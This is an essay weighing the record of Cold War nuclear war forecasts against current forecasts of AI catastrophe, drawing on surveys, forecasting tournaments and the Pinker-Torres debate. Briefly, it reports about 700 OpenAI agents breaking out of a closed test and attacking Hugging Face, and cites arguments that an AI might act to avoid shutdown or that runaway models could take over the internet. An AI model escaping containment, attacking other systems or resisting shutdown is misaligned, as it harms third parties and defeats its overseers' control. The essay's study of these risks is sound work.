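Petrov's false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. In *Pessimism and Nostalgia in the Second Nuclear Age* (2019), the political scientist Christopher Fettweis writes that Petrov disobeyed orders and averted an accidental nuclear war. A NATO exercise that same autumn may also have alarmed Moscow. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books describes that autumn as the closest call between the Cuban crisis and the present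 conflict over Ukraine.

The claim that Petrov averted a war may be too strong, because he could not launch anything himself. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors and then the political leaders would still have had to believe it, and ground radars would have shown no missiles. An American surprise attack with only five missiles would also have made little sense, as Petrov later said. But the radars could have detected missiles only late in their flight, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill and afraid of a surprise attack. Nobody knows what he would have done in those few minutes.

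There were other false alarms. In 1979 American officers wrongly told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that hundreds of Soviet missiles were incoming. According to Fettweis, Brzezinski chose not to wake President Carter.

Nina Tannenwald, who answered Mueller in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, argued that there had been enough near misses to demonstrate the danger. The magazine's editor summed up her question as why anyone would keep playing Russian roulette. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, each turn has a one-in-six chance of being fatal. If the Cold War had included twelve near misses at those odds, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 11%, compared with 78% at odds of one in fifty. A long list of near misses without a war is therefore partly evidence that most of them carried a low risk of war, though one or two could still have carried a high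 risk.

Luck is the explanation most favourable to forecasters who feared war. If the chance of war was one in three over Cuba and 5% in each of five other crises, the chance of avoiding war in all six was 2/3 × 0.95^5, or about 52%. Even with risks this high, anyone who was sure there would be a war was badly overconfident.

### Exaggeration

Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) argued that the superpowers would probably have stayed at peace even if nobody had invented the bomb. Both remembered the Second World War, which had killed some 50 million people. Each had emerged from it dominant in its own sphere, without a grievance worth another world war. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Both sides also believed that a small war could easily grow into an intolerable one, with or without nuclear weapons.

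Mueller argues that a Soviet attack on Western Europe would have meant a long war against American industry. Stalin knew what that industry could produce because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and more combat vehicles (12,161) than Germany had in 1939. Mueller also points out that vast American superiority in atomic weapons did not stop the communist attack on South Korea in 1950. He thinks the American response taught Moscow not to try anything similar again, and would have done so without the bomb.

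Mueller compared a repeat of the Second World War to a jump from the fifth floor and a nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth. He said that anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying is very unlikely to try either. Jervis replied that most people in Germany, Italy and Japan survived the war and many later prospered, and that the Allies were better off for having fought. A government can hope to come out ahead in a conventional war, especially if it expects a quick victory like Germany's in 1940 or Israel's in 1967. Jervis added that two satisfied countries may still fight if each can make itself safer only by making the other less safe.

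The two men agreed more than the titles of their articles suggest. Jervis accepted that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied, that modern countries have relatively little to gain from war, and that Hitler was exceptional in his willingness to risk one. They disagreed mainly about why peace was so likely. Both views are hard to reconcile with Morgenthau's belief that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war.

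In a 2018 article, Mueller blames Cold War alarm on a habit of inferring "desperate intent from apparent capacity". Kennedy's advisers risked a similar mistake when they counted the countries that could build a bomb. But Mueller also grants that disasters were possible, and that a healthy appreciation of the dangers improved strategy and safety practices. To that extent, he accepts that fear helped to prevent a war.

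Fettweis explains nuclear pessimism psychologically, though he writes mostly about experts since the end of the Cold War. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, many analysts expected more nuclear states, regional nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism. Fettweis counts nine nuclear states in both 1990 and 2017, and finds that the number of warheads fell from 59,534 to 14,915.

He thinks the analysts expected worse because they remembered the Cold War as simpler and safer than it was. People tend to recall the pleasant parts of the past, forget confusing details, and feel present emotions more strongly than old ones. They also know how the Cold War ended, while the uncertainty of the future is stressful.

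This psychology does little to show that Snow or Russell exaggerated. Fettweis, writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, considers the Cold War to have been truly dangerous, with a dozen or more crises that raised tensions higher than anything in the 25 years after it. His argument also gives some reason to doubt that they exaggerated, because people who find the old fears absurd are judging them with the knowledge that the war did not come.

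Gavin accepts part of Mueller's case. He calls the record of explaining and predicting nuclear politics "abysmal", and notes that by 1947 people considered a third world war almost inevitable. But he says declassified documents show that Cold War crises were often far more dangerous than people had thought. He also thinks official alarm about new nuclear states partly served American interests. Even a weak country's bomb could deter the United States from using force as it wished, so the United States had a reason to resist proliferation no matter how small the chance of nuclear war was.

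If Mueller is right, the forecasters who confidently predicted war overestimated the danger, and neither bad luck nor good policy explains their error. Even those who gave modest odds may have set them too high.

### What the archives can settle

Scholars have found no Soviet plan for a surprise attack on the United States, and The Wilson Quarterly adds that Soviet planners, like American ones, assumed that the enemy would be the aggressor. Mueller cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who examined the records of the Soviet alliance and found that all its war scenarios began with an attack by NATO. These findings are good evidence that Vandenberg and others exaggerated the danger of a deliberate Soviet attack, but they do not show that an accidental war was unlikely, because two governments that each expect a surprise attack are more likely to believe a false alarm.

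Soviet leaders may also have lacked a plan to attack because they had no wish to, as Mueller thinks, or because American nuclear weapons led them to drop the idea. Experts have interpreted Soviet attitudes differently. Fettweis quotes the historian Richard Pipes's claim that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war, while Mueller cites Pipes for the view that Soviet interests lay in avoiding a general war. Both claims could be true, since a government may believe it could win a war and still not want one.

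American records offer some support for the view that nuclear weapons prevented war. In a war game during Kennedy's presidency, officials played out a crisis over Berlin and realised that they would not go to war for the city because of the damage the Soviets could inflict. Mueller could answer that the prospect of a conventional war as bad as the Second World War would have deterred them too.

*Predicting The Past* (2025), an article in the *American Historical Review*, proposes a stricter way to use archives. Historians would state their assumptions, predict what happened where the record has gaps, and check those predictions when new documents appear. A historian who thought the world had been lucky might predict that files still closed to researchers contain more false alarms that reached political leaders. One who agreed with Mueller might predict that those files contain few signs that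 Soviet leaders considered an attack and gave it up for fear of the bomb.

Even complete archives would not show how likely a war that never happened was, or what Stalin would have done in a world without nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* says nobody can prove or disprove Mueller's argument. Gavin points out that historians have studied millions of pages on the First World War and still disagree about what caused it.

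Each explanation may be right about a different route to war. The evidence that the danger was exaggerated is strongest for a planned Soviet attack. Prevention plausibly explains why leaders backed down over Berlin and Cuba, and luck probably mattered most in accidents and false alarms. The Soviet archives therefore count heavily against Vandenberg, who feared a planned attack, but much less against Snow, who also feared accidents.

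### Judging a warning by its accuracy or its effect

Matthew Connelly and nine co-authors studied American forecasts and war games in *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'* (2012). Many of the forecasts were wrong, but the researchers consider the effort invaluable, according to The Wilson Quarterly's summary. Officials had little history to guide them because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. They had to imagine one, and doing so taught them that it was unthinkable.

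In 1953, President Eisenhower had three teams of experts prepare competing long-term strategies towards the Soviet Union. Many strategists favoured a preventive war. After hearing the results at an all-day meeting, Eisenhower largely ruled this out and said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one.

Connelly and his colleagues concede that this work also did harm. The United States built a huge arsenal and kept it ready to fire at very short notice. Officials also used forecasts in disputes over money and influence within the government. *Horizons of Expectation* (McCray 2013) highlights this point from their article. After the Strategic Air Command won control of the nuclear war plan in 1960, its computer simulations showed new weaknesses in the Navy's aircraft carriers and missile submarines, which strengthened the case for buying more bombers.

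The benefits came mostly from conditional forecasts. Eisenhower's teams and the Berlin players asked what would follow if the United States chose a certain strategy or went to war, and their answers could be useful even if war was unlikely. Vandenberg's false warning about the timing of a Soviet attack was more dangerous, because he and others were talking about attacking the Soviet Union first. The government chose a military build-up instead, but the same alarm could have helped start the war Vandenberg predicted.

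People who issue a warning cannot know in advance what it will lead to, which is a problem for anyone who would judge warnings by their effects. Few people would object to the inaccuracy of a false prediction of certain war if it had frightened governments into preventing one, but a warning can also help lead to war. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration warned that Saddam Hussein might threaten the world with nuclear weapons. The warning helped to win support for a war that, according to Mueller, killed more people than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a more accurate warning would have given much less reason to invade.

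How well a forecaster's probability matched events is a separate question from what good or harm the warning did, so a warning does not count as accurate just because it was useful.

Less than eight months after the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link so that their leaders could reach each other quickly in an emergency. The expense was so small compared with the harm of a nuclear war that even a 1% chance of another such crisis ending in war would have justified the link.

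## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and their makers' record so far

People who warn of an AI catastrophe often give a probability, which few famous nuclear forecasters did, but many give no deadline. The main recent figures for AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, but Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that it collected the answers in December 2024. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

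In the latest survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the average was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) takes the wording of the question from the 2023 survey, in which the median was 5% and the average 16.2%. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

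The question has no deadline, so a catastrophe in 2030 and one in 2300 would both count. It also combines two outcomes, so a researcher who answers 10% may think human extinction very unlikely and a permanent loss of human power much more likely.

Answers to such surveys depend heavily on the wording. The same researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. The choice of respondents could also skew the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers optimistic about what the field can achieve, while AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less.

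### Warnings from individuals

Several people inside those companies gave their own figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Coxon gave no probability, but wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view, and that he thought the risk from today's models was low. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports the ten-year period correctly in the article, but the summary at the top shortens it to "this decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of extinction before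 the end of 2030 would be about 4%.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives a 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half. It also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. The article gives no deadline for either figure.

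Irving and Nanda were among twelve people interviewed by Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI risk. Palisade concedes that the twelve are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, most of those who agreed to be interviewed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are over-represented. Like Mueller's collection of nuclear warnings, the interviews show that some well-informed people hold a view, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

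In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The incident bears out warnings that AI systems may break rules to reach a goal, but it does not show whether any forecast of catastrophe is correct.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% (median) | None | None |
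| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | About 2036 | None |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | 10% | "Potentially within a decade" | None |
| Irving | Human extinction | About 50% | None reported | None reported |
| Nanda | Human extinction | At least 10% | None reported | None reported |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | "Could" | End of the decade | None |
| More than 270 experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 10% | Five years | No further safeguards |

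The figure of 10% recurs in this table with different meanings. Hubinger means the death of everyone within ten years. The MIT group's experts would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Their forecast also applies only if neither governments nor companies introduce substantial safeguards. No deadline in the table has passed, so none of these forecasts can be scored yet. If Irving set a deadline and humanity survived it, even his forecast would receive a log-score penalty of only 0.69, compared with an infinite penalty for Snow's certainty.

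Other warnings are too vague to score. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which the heads of several AI companies signed in 2023, calls for the world to give the danger the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, but includes no probability, deadline or condition. A poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews used words instead of numbers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A respondent could find such a risk very plausible and still consider a catastrophe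 unlikely.

Forecasts of outcomes less severe than extinction can be much more precise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expects about two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as today. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will also be authoritarian by then.

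### Deadlines for action

Hinton told Congress in September 2026 that perhaps a year remained to act before it might be too late to prevent a disaster. The disaster itself could come many years later, so his remark will not have been wrong just because nothing terrible has happened by the end of 2027. Judging it would require knowing whether measures taken after the deadline could still have worked, which nobody can observe unless someone tries them. In 1965 the Gilpatric committee likewise warned that the world was approaching a point of no return on nuclear proliferation, without saying when the bombs would appear.

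Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of runaway models could take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to a Kommersant article on a Politico poll. This danger is far less severe than extinction. We will soon know whether such an attack has happened, but its absence would not prove that the models were incapable of one, because Amodei was talking about what they could do.

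### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about AI and nuclear war. They made forecasts in four stages from June to October, first giving their own probabilities and later discussing them in teams. Each team wrote down its members' main arguments, and the institute offered prizes for persuasive ones.

Some answers would not be known until 2100, so for questions with deadlines after 2030 the institute asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about distant questions, but it may also reward them for knowing their colleagues' opinions.

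The table gives median forecasts from two accounts of the results. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the nuclear weapons account alone and the AI account with Rose Hadshar. A "catastrophe" kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
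| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear extinction | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

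The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, about one in six for AI and one in 54 for nuclear war. Several teams noted that a nuclear war would probably spare remote islands and much of the Southern Hemisphere.

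Hubinger's figure for 2026 is far above any of these. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. The AI experts' 3% by 2100 averages about 0.04% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% averages about 0.005%.

The teams had some history of nuclear war to use but disagreed about how to use it. Some took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, and others started from one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team said this choice could change the estimate tenfold or more. The teams had no comparable history for AI and argued mostly about mechanisms. Those who gave low probabilities said killing everyone would be extremely hard, people would defend themselves, and nobody would hand critical systems to an AI they saw as risky. Those who gave higher probabilities replied that people would hand over control because it was efficient, an AI might act to avoid being shut down, and it might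 need to succeed only once.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

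*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side. A smaller follow-up, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds.

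People who thought AI more dangerous also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This suggests that a general outlook on danger affected the answers as well as knowledge of each subject. (In Tetlock's survey of 1997, by contrast, people who expected more nuclear states did not noticeably expect more nuclear war.)

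About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers discussing the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. They also pointed to the institute's survey of the public, in which estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

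The superforecasters gave low estimates of the risk from AI, but when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

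| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier score is 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The experts gave the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this would count the same surprise several times, because all four results depended on language models improving faster than expected.

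Experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simple rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend. Experts were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in technology, which would explain both their better forecasts on AI and their worse one on hydrogen.

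The participants did much better on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the median superforecaster and the median nuclear expert both correctly expected nine nuclear states in 2024, though this took little skill because the number changes so slowly. They put the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by then at 1.5% and 2% respectively, and none did.

These results do not show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. The institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their long-range estimates of each danger and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

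People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But these scores measure how well people predict one another's answers. Hadshar and the institute point out that the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together.

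The surprise over AI progress still matters for the superforecasters' low figures, which partly reflected doubt that advanced AI would arrive soon. But even when they assumed advanced AI by 2070, they put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Someone who accepts the rest of their reasoning but expects faster progress would therefore still give a much lower figure than Hubinger or Hinton.

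### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In April 2025, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI then kills humanity.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annual revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18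 billion. The group judged most of its descriptive predictions, such as impressive but unreliable AI agents, to be on schedule.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have some freedom in how to do it. A simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75%, but the group preferred the less flattering figure of 65% because almost half of those predictions were about computing power. For the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, the score also depends on which forecast is used. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace that its model actually implied.

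The scenario's final acceleration was to start at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months, which moves the start to late 2027 and the end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The original dates were also never quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they accepted a less likely story to include more detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The same article, by a writer who had worked on the scenario, praises Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the next five years. Most of them held up well, and in some of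 his errors he expected progress too late rather than too early. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

Like Kokotajlo's group, other forecasters expected too much of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year as mostly false. It also records a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. That did not happen, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. But they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

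Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that overshooting on some tests gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. It finds that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so the overshooting is stronger evidence against their views than against those of the other forecasters.

All these graded predictions, like the estimates of the first Soviet bomb, concern a capability. A scenario can be right about the capability and wrong about the catastrophe, so the grades for 2025 do not test *AI 2027*'s account of how AI would kill people. Even on timing, its authors doubted that they could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the final acceleration would begin in 2027.

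## Whether the nuclear record justifies discounting forecasts of AI catastrophe

Nobody can score forecasts of AI catastrophe yet, so some sceptics judge them by how earlier warnings turned out. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known argument of this kind in *Enlightenment now* (2018). He concedes that the absence of an event can never refute someone who gave only a probability. But he thinks the number of false nuclear predictions, more than seventy in Mueller's collection, "suggests that prognosticators are biased toward scaring people".

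Pinker adds that the deadlines fell at different times over several decades, presumably to show that the forecasts failed separately. The spread of deadlines shows this less well than it seems to, because forecasts with different deadlines can still cover the same years. Suppose three people in 1960 had predicted a nuclear war by 1970, 1980 and 1990 respectively. A war in 1965 would have made all three right, so their failures would not count as three separate tests.

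Pinker makes a better point about nuclear terrorism, which he notes has never happened, "in defiance of forty years of expert predictions". A terrorist attack would have different causes from a war between states, so nuclear terrorism is a second danger that many experts overrated.

In an essay for *The Globe and Mail* adapted from the book, Pinker explains why he expects such errors. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for a rare catastrophe mostly reflects how strongly the forecaster expects it. He thinks these expectations are too high because people overestimate dangers they can easily picture and give bad news more weight than good. Commentators also have an incentive to sound alarmed, since audiences tend to see pessimists as serious.

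Pinker compares the fear that AI will annihilate humanity to the panic over the Y2K bug, a fault in old programs that stored only the last two digits of the year. Experts had warned of crashing planes and failing power plants on 1 January 2000, but very little happened. His case against AI catastrophe rests mainly on other arguments, and if these are sound, the nuclear record adds little to them. He says that people who fear an AI with a will to power confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In his view, evolution combined the two in humans, but a designer need not combine them in a machine. He also thinks an AI could destroy humanity by accident only if its designers were brilliant enough to build an all-powerful system and foolish enough to give it control without testing it.

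In the same essay, he also lists nuclear war with climate change among the threats that are "real and nowhere near being solved". He therefore accepts that a danger can be serious even though dozens of people wrongly predicted it would end in disaster. By the same reasoning, the failed nuclear predictions cannot show that the danger from AI is imaginary.

### Torres's critique and Pinker's reply

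A year later, the philosopher Émile Torres, who studies threats to human survival, criticized the chapter in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019). Torres objected that Pinker had listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell among experts who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, when Russell is one of the best-known people warning of it. Russell told Torres that the description was incorrect. Torres also argued that many people who worry about extinction are optimists about technology who expect a splendid future if humanity survives. This makes it less likely that their warnings come from a generally gloomy temperament.

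The mathematician Olle Häggström sided with Torres in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019). He recommended Torres's essay and complained that bad scholarship was accumulating in Pinker's recent work.

Torres's longer paper, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, has more to do with forecasting. Torres checked the source Pinker cites for his claim that estimates of extreme risks run too high. The source is a few pages of Pinker's own earlier book, which discuss terrorism and mention neither of the two biases he blames for the high estimates.

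Torres also lists biases that could make people underestimate a catastrophe, such as overconfidence and the observation selection effect. People can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, so a past without extinction may make them feel safer than they are. Anyone alive to check an old prediction of extinction will find that it failed, however good the forecaster was. This effect does not excuse Snow's and Kennedy's failed predictions, because plenty of people would have survived to see them come true.

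Eric Chivian, a Harvard professor who had spent almost 40 years working to prevent nuclear war, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that Pinker "taps into the need we all have to reassure ourselves". It is easy to suggest a bias towards either comfort or alarm, so only scored forecasts can show which is stronger. The forecasts that Tetlock collected give Pinker limited support, since experts slightly overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but slightly underestimated changes to national borders.

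Pinker answered in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog (Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019)). He said Russell's own article gave reasons for optimism and listed five ways people would manage the risks. He argued that engineers never build a complex machine to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. He also said that Torres had a career to protect. That may be a reason to check Torres's claims, but it is not evidence about AI.

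Pinker replied that the AI threat was "completely hypothetical" and that most AI researchers dismissed it. The second claim does not fit the latest AI Impacts survey, in which about half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Neither the Salon article nor his reply discussed the failed nuclear predictions.

### Later arguments about false alarms

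Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, has answered several arguments of this type. *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024) takes its title from an online thread which pointed out that people once feared coffee, but it turned out to be safe. Alexander summed up the reasoning as "I can think of one thing that didn't happen, therefore nothing happens".

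Pinker's argument is better than that, because he has dozens of cases and suggests a cause. But a list of warnings about coffee, overpopulation and nuclear war has the same flaw as Mueller's collection, because its compilers looked for predicted disasters that did not happen. A fair list would also include the 1974 warning by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland that common industrial gases would damage the ozone layer. Researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. The list would also include epidemiologists' warnings of a pandemic in the decades before Covid-19, and Winston Churchill's warnings about Germany in the 1930s.

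In another post, Alexander imagines a doctor advising people who are testing a drug at higher and higher doses (Astral Codex Ten Podcast). The doctor warns before each increase that the new dose might not be safe. Nothing goes wrong at 100, 250 or 500 milligrams, so the others decide the doctor is a fraud, and they die at 1,000. Alexander concludes that a warning that something "will happen eventually" and might happen now isn't proved wrong each time nothing happens.

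Whether that excuse works depends on how confident the doctor was of harm. If the doctor gave each of the first three doses a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that none would was 0.9³, or 73%, so the harmless outcome is no reason to think less of the doctor. At 90% each, the chance was 0.1³, or one in a thousand. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for several months because people might misuse it, and its release did little obvious harm. That is very weak evidence against a warning about a far more capable system, unless the company had been nearly sure that GPT-2 would cause harm.

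In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can get a probability from a record of similar events, from a well-tested theory or from personal judgment. Human extinction by AI has no such record or theory, so they think the published figures are guesses that governments should not rely on. Unlike Pinker, who claims that the figures are too high, they claim that the figures carry hardly any information, which would make a forecast of 0.01% no more trustworthy than one of 10%.

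### The discount as arithmetic

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change someone's mind. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that a person held before hearing the warning. Let h be the chance that experts would warn if the danger were real, and f the chance that they would warn if it were not. After the warning, the probability is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability that a danger is real and thinks experts would warn of it 90% of the time if it were. If experts would also warn 60% of the time when the danger is not real, their warning raises the probability to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.57), or about 7%. If the false-alarm rate is only 10%, the probability rises to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. The table gives results for other starting probabilities and false-alarm rates, with h still at 90%.

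| False-alarm rate (f) | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 32% | 69% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 14% | 43% |
| 60% | 0.15% | 7% | 27% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the experts warn equally often whether or not the danger is real, so their warning provides no evidence and the person keeps the original estimate. A poor record can therefore cancel the increase a warning would have caused, but it cannot take the estimate to zero. A warning would lower the estimate only if experts were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and nobody in this debate claims that.

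Pinker and Torres probably disagree largely about how likely AI catastrophe was before considering the experts' warning. Someone who starts at 0.1% stays below 1% after hearing the warning, even if the experts are quite reliable, while someone who starts at 20% never falls below 20%. The nuclear record does not help to choose between these starting points. A survey of AI researchers cannot supply one either, because that would count their warning twice. The starting point has to come from reasons that can be judged separately from the warning, such as how AI systems behave in tests and how much power people are likely to give them.

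The nuclear record also doesn't show how often experts warn of a danger when it is real (h). Estimating that would require catastrophes that happened, and there was no nuclear war. The 90% in the table is therefore an assumption. If h were only 60%, then with a false-alarm rate of 60%, warnings would be equally likely whether or not the danger was real, so they would be no evidence of it.

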